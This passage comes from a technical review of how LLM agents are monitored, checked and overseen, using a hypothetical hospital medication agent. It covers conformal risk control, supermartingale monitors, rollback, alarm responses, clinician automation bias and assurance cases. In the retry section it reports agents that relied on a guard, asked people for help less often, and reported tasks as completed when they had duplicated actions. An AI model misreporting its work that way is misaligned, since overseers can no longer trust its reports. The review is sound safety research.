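If two steps score 0.1 and 0.3 and the rest score 0, the run's score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.37. The software accepts the run if its score is at or below the calibrated threshold. Otherwise, it withholds the answer, tries again or asks a person. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, since only complete runs have to be exchangeable.

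ToolChain-CRC limits the share of *all* runs that it accepts and that then fail, which can be much lower than the failure rate among accepted runs. In one test, a simple agent searched public texts and used a counting tool, and the tasks became harder partway through. After the change, ToolChain-CRC met its 8% target with a rate of 5.5%, but it accepted only 13.6% of the tasks. If the 5.5% is a share of all runs, as in the paper's definition, about 40% of the accepted answers were wrong. A hospital that cares about the lists it releases should therefore ask for the failure rate among those lists.

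Staff also can't measure the controlled quantity on a live system because, as Li points out, computing it requires the true answers, which nobody has while the agent is working. The hospital can count how many lists the detector flags each day, but that count may stay the same while undetected failures double. It can estimate the undetected failures only by having pharmacists check some of the lists the detector passed.

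### A guarantee for every moment

Conformal risk control sets a threshold once. A hospital would also want to monitor results continuously and act as soon as they justify a change. With an ordinary statistical test, repeated checking makes a false conclusion more likely, because each check is another opportunity for chance variation to look like a real effect.

Statisticians can avoid this with an imaginary betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the agent's outputs are good. The bets are set so that, whatever has happened so far, the gambler's money does not grow on average if the failure rate is at or above the target. A quantity with this property is a *supermartingale*, and one that starts at 1 and never becomes negative is a *test supermartingale*. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that a test supermartingale ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, this means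 that if the failure rate is too high, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts and however often anyone checks.

For a target of 5%, suppose each good output multiplies the money by 1.025 and each failure multiplies it by 0.525. At a failure rate of exactly 5%, the average factor is 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1, so the game is fair. At a higher rate, the gambler loses on average. Reaching 20 units takes 122 good outputs if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 26 more. Once the money reaches 20, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is not consistently at or above 5%.

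Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, run one such game for each of 15 possible thresholds. Once a game reaches its required sum, the software treats that threshold as certified. It uses the most permissive certified threshold to decide which outputs to release, and if it has certified none, it releases nothing. Their result has this form, where N is the number of outputs released so far:

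failure rate among released outputs ≤ α + drift allowance + a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√N

With high probability, this bound holds at all times simultaneously. Unlike ToolChain-CRC, the method controls the failure rate among released outputs, but it guarantees the target itself only in the long run. After 100,000 released lists, the shrinking term is about 0.8% for 95% confidence, nearly 80 times the hospital's target, before accounting for a constant that the theorem does not specify.

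The method needs a verdict on every output, including those it withholds, because the games for more permissive thresholds use those verdicts. If the hospital checked only released lists, the guarantee would still hold, but the threshold could never loosen. Khosravi and Huo also describe a version that checks a random sample, but checking one list in ten would make certification take up to about ten times as long.

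A fixed program, such as a check of doses and drug interactions, produces the verdicts, and the guarantee covers only failures that this program detects. If the program read the ward chart through the defective link, it would approve the apixaban list, and the hospital would certify a threshold that lets such lists through. Khosravi and Huo leave unreliable verifiers, such as language-model judges, as an open problem.

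Tests of the method used targets between 5% and 40%, mostly on medical, legal, financial and mathematical questions. In 480 replayed sequences of questions and 100 sequences from models still in training, the failure rate among released answers never exceeded the target during the monitored period. Much stricter targets would require far more cases. The method sizes its bets by the margin observed so far, and at the hospital's target this margin can't exceed 1 in 10,000. Certifying a threshold with 95% confidence overall would take about 700 million accepted cases without a failure. Always betting the most the method allows would reduce this to about 140,000, which is still more than a year of the hospital's discharges.

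### Proven limits

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a minimum for the share of outputs that any system must withhold. If a share μ of outputs fail and at most a share α of released outputs may fail, then:

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

The medication agent fails in 14% of cases, and the hospital's limit for failures of any kind is 0.2%. Even a perfect detector would have to withhold 13.8% of lists, or about 13,800 a year, and a real detector would also withhold good lists. Only a better agent can reduce the 13.8%. More calibration data would not help, because the agent would still produce just as many bad lists.

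Kotte also proves that no method can both release outputs and guarantee their failure rate at every moment if conditions can change in any way and the system learns outcomes only for the outputs it releases. In the hospital, by contrast, pharmacists check the flagged lists, but the hospital learns whether a released list was wrong only if somebody later reports harm. It would therefore also need to check released lists at random.

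Even with a verdict on every output, a monitor's guarantee does not hold under every kind of change. Kotte describes such a monitor as valid under arbitrary change, but the theorem for Khosravi and Huo's closely related method assumes that a safe threshold does not suddenly become unsafe. That assumption seems hard to avoid, since past verdicts can't reveal a change that begins with the next case.

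*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) considers a more abstract problem, in which a detector learns from examples of true statements. There is a collection of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector receives an endless list of the true statements in one of these worlds and can check which statements a language model would produce. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model ever produces a false statement. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the detector could also work out which world it is in, and for most collections of worlds it can't.

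The reason is that true examples never rule out a world in which even more is true. Suppose that in one world every whole number is "true", and that each other world has some largest true number. The model produces every whole number, so it makes errors in all worlds except the first. After the detector has received 1 to 1,000, the list may continue upwards, or it may repeat these numbers for ever. If the detector decides that the model is sound, the list can start repeating until it changes its mind, and then continue upwards again. No detector can settle on the right answer for every such list. (Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, the multiples of each whole number, and state that detection is impossible there. But that case is easy, because the smallest number that ever appears on the list identifies the world.)

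If the detector also receives false statements labelled false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds. The detector waits until the model produces a statement labelled false. The proof assumes that every label is correct and sets no limit on how long detection takes.

Neither result helps much in judging whether a detector can spot a failure in one particular run. The theory doesn't include prompts or deadlines, and it concerns whether a model *ever* errs, which current models are already known to do. It does support collecting labelled failures, which the hospital would need for calibration anyway.

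### Drift and model updates

The guard's rule about doses makes no assumption about the agent or the patients, so it still holds after the hospital replaces the model or opens a new ward. Changes to the surrounding software can break it, for example if an update gives the agent a second way to send lists or the pharmacy switches from milligrams to micrograms. Schneider warns that a system may contain many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all.

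Conformal risk control depends on exchangeability, which usually fails when the patients, the records or the model change. After each model update, the hospital would need at least 9,999 new labelled runs. Collecting the runs from live discharges would take 36 days, and labelling them would take a pharmacist about two working years.

Thresholds chosen under one set of conditions can fail badly under another. Kotte took thresholds meant to keep the failure rate among released answers to 10% on one set of questions and applied them to a different set. The failure rate exceeded 10% in 14 of 16 cases. A method that kept adjusting its threshold did no better at any of seven settings. With a monitor that had full feedback, the failure rate never exceeded the target, because the monitor withheld answers it could not certify.

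Li tested the problem on classifiers of network traffic. The calibrated method returns a set of possible labels that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. On traffic from a different dataset, it missed this target in all 12 tests, although the classifier's single best guess was still right up to 78% of the time. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, which at least gave a visible warning.

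Opoku and Banahene extend their guarantee to changing conditions by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones. The limit then becomes α plus an allowance for drift, which depends on how much current runs differ from the weighted calibration runs and how much such differences affect the failure rate. Both quantities must be estimated. In one test with a target of 8%, the estimated margin for drift and limited data had a median of 67.5 percentage points, so the guarantee was almost useless. The actual rate of accepted failures was only 0.3%, but the software intervened in 97.7% of runs.

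Khosravi and Huo's method allows the model to change between cases, as long as each update is complete before the next output. But a threshold certified for the old model may be unsafe if the new one is worse, so one version of the method cancels every certificate and restarts the games on a fixed schedule. In 160 sequences arranged to be as difficult as possible, the basic method never exceeded the target, partly because it released nothing in 9 of the 16 test settings. This contradicts the paper's claim that the method keeps releasing outputs in every setting.

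A restart requires 100 to 400 cases at the targets Khosravi and Huo tested. At the hospital's target, it would require at least the 140,000 cases calculated above, so if the model were replaced every three months, no version would be certified before it was replaced.

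## What happens after an alarm

A flag on the apixaban list prevents harm only if the response corrects the list in time, and a poor response can also ruin runs that were going well. The main responses differ in what they can put right:

| Response | What it restores or protects | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent | Nothing directly; the agent may correct its draft | Anything the agent has already sent |
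| Block the action | Keeps the pharmacy's records as they were | Earlier actions, and the error in the agent's working list |
| Retry | A step that had no effect the first time | An effect that the first attempt did have |
| Roll back | The agent's input and any records with a saved copy | A message someone has read, or a drug the patient has taken |
| Stop safely | Nothing; it prevents further damage | Earlier actions, and the delay for a patient without a list |
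| Hand over to a person | Whatever that person can still correct | The same irreversible effects, and the time the review takes |

### Warnings and blocked actions

A warning adds text to the agent's input and leaves the agent to correct the error. This is a weak response, since no response fully removed the error in the 95 failed runs Wang and colleagues studied. But in Agarwal and Jain's tests, instructions tied to a known failure did better than general advice to review the work, so the content of the warning matters.

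Blocking stops the list with apixaban from reaching the pharmacy, whatever the agent does next. But apixaban stays on the agent's working list, so the agent may include it in the next draft too. The harness therefore has to correct the entry or pass the case on.

### Why a retry can repeat an action

Resending a discharge list after a timeout can create a second prescription. An *idempotency key* lets the pharmacy's system recognise the duplicate.

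Ordinary software can resend a stored copy of a request, but an agent's model writes the request again, so its content and form may change. Wang and colleagues point out that a key derived from the original may then no longer match. Mansoor and colleagues, for example, compute the key from the agent's identity, the action type, its content and a time interval. If the first request reads "bisoprolol 2.5 mg once daily" and the retry reads "bisoprolol 2.5 mg every morning", they get different keys and the pharmacy treats them as two requests. Even an identical request gets a new key if the retry falls in the next time interval.

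*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action, using nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services such as billing and email. When a service had carried out a request but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before resending and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

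More careful checking can't solve this problem. If the agent resends a request after finding no sign of it for ten minutes, and the original is delayed for longer than that, both will arrive. Waiting works only if the longest possible delay is known. With simulated delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

Keys worked much better. When every service accepted them, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

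Models can also pick the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". The hospital's harness should therefore create one key per discharge list, based on the case number and not the wording, and attach it to every attempt.

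A safeguard can make an agent less careful. GPT-6 Sol was told that one of Li's guards would check before any identical retry. When requests were delayed, the model then asked a person for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and the duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Agents also rarely reported the problem, and in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, they reported the task as completed.

### What a rollback can restore

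A rollback returns the system to an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own context, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes in the outside world, which it can reverse only in part. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring the outside state exactly:

- The system recorded the earlier state in full.
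- The agent already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A draft on the hospital's own server can meet all three conditions, but a list that the pharmacy has received fails the third. Deleting the list doesn't make the pharmacist forget it or put the tablets back on the shelf.

For such effects, the best response is often *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one. A refund compensates for a payment, although the customer goes without the money in the meantime. *POLAR* (2026) traces the method to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987 for long database transactions. Agent software such as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) first retries temporary errors, then prompts the model for an alternative, and only then compensates for completed actions in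 reverse order. If the medication agent had updated the patient's record, sent the list and booked a delivery, the software would cancel the delivery, withdraw the list and restore the record.

Compensation can come too late. If the patient has already taken apixaban, cancelling the delivery prevents further doses but not the bleeding from the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore proposes an interface that marks which effects will remain after a rollback, so users don't assume everything has been undone.

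Restoring an old copy can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, and then another writer changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both changes. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit, but it left overlapping edits unresolved. In the hospital, restoring a patient's record to its 9:00 state could delete an allergy that a nurse entered at 9:10.

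The agent may also repeat its mistake, because returning it to an earlier point removes the text that showed what went wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, restored agents in current frameworks can repeat actions that already took effect, including payments. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) proposes restoring the earlier state while keeping what the agent learned from the failed attempt. In the apixaban case, the agent would need to keep the doctor's entry about the bleeding.

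The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms for handling effects outside the agent were rarer still. The simplest protection is to put irreversible actions last. If the medication agent changes only its own draft until the detector has examined the list, the harness can safely stop the agent at any point before then, as long as the harness notifies someone that the list is unfinished.

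### *The Intervention Paradox*

An accurate detector can still make an agent worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compared runs of the same tasks with and without a detector that could interrupt the agent. Each task has one of four outcomes:

| | Fails with interruptions | Succeeds with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without them** | No change | Recovery |
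| **Succeeds without them** | Disruption | No change |

Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without interruptions. The recovery rate *r* is the share of those failures that become successes, and the disruption rate *d* is the share of successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is then:

gain = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The gain is positive only if *p* is above the break-even failure rate, d/(r + d). If interruptions rescue 30% of failing runs and ruin 30% of runs that would have succeeded, or any other equal shares, they help only an agent that fails more than half the time.

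The detector was a small language model with an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks outside its training data. When it estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a general warning. The team tested both responses with and without calibrating the detector's probabilities. The table shows the best of the four variants for each model on HotPotQA, which asks questions that require several facts, and ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks.

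| Benchmark and model | Success without interruptions | Success with the best variant | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | −26.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

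No variant improved any model on GAIA, so interruptions helped only on ALFWorld, where agents nearly always failed and there were few successes to disrupt.

Vasudev and colleagues traced all the disruptions to runs in which the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one run, the agent immediately identified the star of the series *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The detector interrupted it, the agent began searching, and two more interruptions followed. The agent ran out of steps without answering.

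A better detector would have helped only a little. If the harness had interrupted only the runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11. The detector's timing hardly mattered for Qwen-3-8B. Success was 51% with the detector and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate, compared with 57% with no interruptions. The AUROC of 0.94 was pooled across only 21 test tasks, so it may partly reflect differences in task difficulty.

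The study was limited to 100 tasks from HotPotQA, 30 from GAIA and 202 from ALFWorld, two very simple responses, and open models well behind today's leaders. The gain of 2.8 points is smaller than the 4 points the study could reliably detect. The published counts of recoveries and disruptions also don't fit the main results. They list 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax-M2.1, which would leave its success almost unchanged. The study gives convincing evidence of large losses for these agents, but not of the exact values of *r* and *d*.

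Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *p*, *r* and *d* in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning on interruptions. In their ALFWorld pilot, the estimated failure rate of 89% exceeded the estimated break-even rate of 82%, which correctly predicted a gain. A pilot that small would be of little use to the hospital, because 50 medication cases would contain only about seven failures from which to estimate *r*.

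### Lost completions and prevented harm

Suppose interruptions rescue 40% of the medication agent's failing runs (*r* = 0.4) and ruin 5% of its sound ones (*d* = 0.05). The break-even failure rate is then 0.05/0.45, or about 11%.

| Cases that fail without interruptions | Runs rescued a year | Runs ruined a year | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 5,600 | 4,300 | +1.3 points |
| 1% | 400 | 4,950 | −4.6 points |

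Improving the agent therefore makes a useful response harmful, even though the detector and the response have not changed. A less disruptive response would help. If the detector flags 5% of sound runs, *d* = 0.05 means that every false alarm ruins a run that would otherwise have been completed. If only one false alarm in ten did so, the break-even rate would fall to 1.2%.

The formula counts every failure equally, but a hospital may gladly give up some completed runs to prevent a fatal bleed. Let *k* be the number of lost completions it would accept to avoid one average failure. Interruptions are then worthwhile if:

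k × p × r > (1 − p) × d, or p > d ÷ (k × r + d)

At a 1% failure rate, *k* must be above about 12. If rescues are spread evenly, the 400 rescued runs include 20 harmful failures, so the hospital loses about 250 completions for each harmful failure it avoids. If a pharmacist needs 30 minutes to finish each lost case by hand, avoiding one harmful failure takes about 124 hours of work. That much work seems reasonable to prevent a serious bleed, but not a mild rash.

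This reasoning holds only if the ruined runs stop safely. If they produced wrong lists instead, and 5% of those lists harmed patients, the interruptions would cause about 250 harmful failures a year while preventing 20.

The same distinction affects how to interpret MiniMax-M2.1's result on HotPotQA. Interruptions raised the share of runs without any answer from 3.3% to 46.1%. Given the success rates, wrong answers must have fallen from about 33% of runs to between 15% and 19%. Someone who can handle a missing answer but not a wrong one might prefer the agent with interruptions, even though its success rate was 26 percentage points lower.

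### How well people check flagged work

Even where the law requires human oversight, a pharmacist reviewing a flagged list can miss an error or change a list that was correct. Human review therefore has its own recovery and disruption rates.

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that measured both kinds of mistake. Thirty pharmacists each compared 200 photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images. For half of the photographs, they had advice from an image-recognition system. One group saw only yes-or-no advice, and the other also saw the system's estimated probabilities. About a quarter of the bottles held the wrong drug.

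| Bottle and advice | Correct decisions without advice | With yes-or-no advice | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, system rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, system approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, system approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, system rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Correct alarms helped pharmacists find wrong drugs, but false alarms led them to reject more correct ones. Showing probabilities seems to have reduced the damage from bad advice. The evidence is limited for cases where the system approved a wrong drug, since each group made only 30 such decisions and their results differed by two decisions.

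These rates affect whether the hospital can stay within its limit of ten harmful failures a year. At a 1% failure rate, a detector with 90% coverage would pass 45 of the agent's 50 harmful failures to pharmacists in time. The pharmacists would have to correct at least 40 of those 45, or 89%, to stay within the limit. At the 91.8% correction rate in the table, about nine harmful failures would remain. At the pharmacists' unaided rate of 81.2%, 13 or 14 would remain. Checking a medication list is a different task from comparing photographs, so the hospital would need to measure its own rate.

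Fluent text may be harder to check than a photograph. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which doctors in Pakistan worked through cases with optional help from GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those whose GPT-4o advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice was error-free.

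People may also trust a system more after it has been right several times. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

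Reviewers catch many errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 notes drafted by a model. One note described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the passage, and the least experienced of the six left it in.

The form of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the advice in 30% of cases, compared with 80% for those who saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses. But radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation followed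 wrong advice at a similar rate, 31%, so the reasoning itself did not clearly protect against it.

A warning attached to each case also helped in a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and half of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating is a simple detector, but the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from it and how much from the accuracy information.

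None of these experiments varied the number of alarms, so they provide little evidence about *alarm fatigue*, the tendency to respond less carefully after many false alarms. In the pharmacists' trial, the system rejected 38 of every 100 bottles, and 22 of those rejections were correct. At a 1% failure rate, only 15% of the medication detector's alarms would be correct, so pharmacists using it would have much more reason to stop trusting them.

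Asking for approval before every risky action would add to the pharmacists' workload. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs through a gate that asks a person for approval before any action it can't classify as harmless or exactly reversible. It would have asked 1,904 times, slightly more often than a simple rule that asks before every change to data. At that rate, the medication agent would generate about 157,000 requests a year. The hospital could find out how many requests its pharmacists can handle by adding medication lists with known errors to their queue and comparing how many of the errors they catch on quiet and busy days.

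## How a detector supports a safety argument

An assurance case for the hypothetical medication agent has to combine the figures for the agent, the detector and the pharmacists into one claim about the whole service. The first attempt fails, partly because the agent and its detector can go wrong for the same reason.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

The builders of an assurance case start with the claim they want to defend, such as "the service causes at most 10 harmful failures per 100,000 discharges". They divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines claims as statements about the system or its surroundings, and evidence as observations, measurements and experiments. The argument is the series of steps from the evidence to the main claim.

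Each step needs a reason why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. A detector that flags 99% of harmful failures may protect fewer than 99% of those patients, because a pharmacist still has to correct the list in time. Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished case to be *indefeasible*, which means roughly that no realistic new information would overturn it. The builders therefore collect doubts about every step. They answer the doubts they can with more evidence, a change in the design or a narrower claim, and record the rest as remaining risks.

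Much of this work comes before any testing. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), by the same authors, lists eight steps for engineering a critical system, from describing its surroundings to completing the assurance case. It traces all failures of modern aircraft to the step in which engineers confirm that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and none to the later step of verifying that the system meets those requirements. Its example is the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. If the hospital's list of hazards left out the possibility that a stopped drug reappears, its agent could pass every test and still harm patients.

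### A short case for the medication agent

Suppose the hospital claims that at most 10 in 100,000 discharges will end in a harmful failure, given its current patients and the current versions of the agent, the detector and the chart system. Five smaller claims support this one.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked, the agent causes at most 698 harmful failures per 100,000 cases | Runs graded by pharmacists | The patients or the model may change |
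| The detector flags nearly all the harmful failures it can observe, in time | Natural and planted failures, with the time of each alarm | Planted failures may be easier to spot |
| Pharmacists correct nearly all the harmful lists it flags | Known errors placed in their ordinary queue | Attention may fall if most alarms are false |
| Hardly any failures have a cause that also blinds the detector | A map of data sources, and faults planted in those sources | Some shared source may be missing from the map |
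| Alarms and reviews cause no significant harm of their own | Sound lists compared before and after review | Reviewers may delay or spoil correct lists |

The figure of 698 is the earlier 700 before rounding. To bring it down to 10, detection and response together must stop the 98.6% calculated earlier. Let *c* be the share that the detector can't observe because of a common cause. Let *d* be the share of the others that it flags in time, and *r* the share of flagged harmful lists that pharmacists correct. Then:

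harmful failures left = 698 × [1 − (1 − c) × d × r]

| Invisible to the detector (*c*) | Flagged in time (*d*) | Corrected (*r*) | Harmful failures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 35 |
| 0% | 100% | 91.8% | 57 |
| 5% | 99% | 91.8% | 95 |

The hospital fails to meet its limit in every row. The 91.8% comes from the trial with photographed medicine bottles. If the hospital's pharmacists did equally well, a perfect detector would still leave 57 failures. If 5% of harmful failures are invisible because the agent and the detector trust the same source, 35 remain even when detection and review are otherwise perfect. To meet the limit under those conditions, the invisible share could be no more than 1.4%.

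The hospital can't make this case for its present agent, and improving the model alone would not be enough. Suppose all 35 invisible failures come from the defective link to the ward chart, and a better model cuts the other 663 failures to 15. The total falls to 50, but the same 35 patients are still harmed because the new model receives the same false records.

If the hospital also repairs the link and gives the detector its own connection to the round notes, the case can succeed. Suppose 50 harmful failures a year remain, 5% of them are invisible to the detector, and it flags 95% of the rest. If the pharmacists catch 91.8% of the flagged failures, about 8.6 a year are left. If the detector flags only 90%, about 10.8 are left and the hospital exceeds its limit again. Because the margin is so small, the case would need good evidence for every rate it uses.

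### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the rates in the formula above is valid because each rate applies only to the cases left by the previous stage. The pharmacists' 91.8%, for example, has to hold for the lists this detector actually flags. The same reasoning does not justify multiplying the miss rates of two detectors when each rate was measured separately.

Suppose the hospital adds a second detector to its present service, and each detector misses 10% of harmful failures. If the misses were independent, both would miss 1%, or 7 of the 698, which seems to meet the limit. But some failures are harder to detect than others. Let each detector miss 2% of the easy failures, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 82% of the hard ones. Each still misses 10% overall. Both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 6.8%, which is 47 failures. In general:

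P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + covariance of the two miss rates across cases

Here m₁ and m₂ are the detectors' average miss rates. When the same cases are hard for both detectors, the covariance is positive and the product m₁m₂ underestimates the chance that both miss. Positive covariance raised the chance of success for the agent steps discussed earlier, because every step had to be right, but it lowers the chance here because the hospital needs only one of the two detectors to work.

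Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the classic test of independence, the experiment with 27 programs mentioned earlier. Students at two American universities wrote the programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object, and had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

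The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two inputs. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

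Knight and Leveson did not conclude that redundancy is useless, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and they replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their main finding held up forty years later, when AI coding agents wrote the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the agents the original specification and varied the agent software, the model and the programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

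Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting could not correct an error that two of the three programs shared. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, apparently about as many as most of the faulty programs did alone.

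Language models share errors too, which matters when one model judges another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers that pairs of models gave when both were wrong. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time on one set of benchmarks. Agreement on errors was higher for models from the same developer or with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, so they may be worse at checking each other than their individual scores suggest.

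Using a judge from another developer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong option with high confidence. The sample is very small, at least one comparison was not statistically significant, and the models are no longer current. But the result suggests that the hospital should not treat agreement between two companies' models as proof that a list is right.

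Giving a second judge different evidence may help more than using a different model. In the tests by Setia and colleagues described earlier, one judge read the trajectory and the other inspected the resulting system. Of the 127 harmful runs, 18 got past both judges, fewer than the 28 that the better judge missed alone but more than the about 11 expected if their misses had been independent.

### A complex system paired with a simple one

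Engineers can multiply probabilities for one kind of two-component system. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied systems in which a complex component, or channel, works alongside one so simple that it may contain no relevant fault. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system contained about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. A second, much simpler system was hard-wired, and either could shut down the reactor.

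Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen case, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one case on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that it fails every time A does. The pair can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect:

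P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because whether B is perfect does not depend on the case. A hard case makes A more likely to fail, but it can't change whether B contains a fault. With two ordinary detectors, a hard case makes both more likely to fail.

In practice, people know neither probability exactly, and some causes can affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance *C* for common causes, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement:

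P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

The bound for a monitor that watches a working system has much the same form. Suppose 100 of the medication agent's 698 harmful failures are doses above the stated maximum, so p_A is 1 in 1,000. The hospital puts the chance that its dose guard is imperfect at 1 in 100 and sets *C* at 1 in 100,000. These values come from Littlewood and Rushby's example. The bound is then about 2 in 100,000, so the expected number of harmful overdoses falls from 100 a year to 2. The guard does not prevent the other 598 failures.

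The figure of 2 is an average over what the hospital doesn't know. Leaving common causes aside, there is a 99% chance that the guard is perfect and no overdose gets through, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect, in which case the theorem allows for all 100 getting through. A regulator responsible for many hospitals might accept that average, but a single hospital should also plan for an imperfect guard, such as by checking a sample of released lists.

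Littlewood and Rushby cite a related result for people who prefer to state their confidence in each claim: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the hospital is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 1,000, and 90% confident that p_B is below 1 in 100, it can be 85% confident that the product is below 1 in 100,000.

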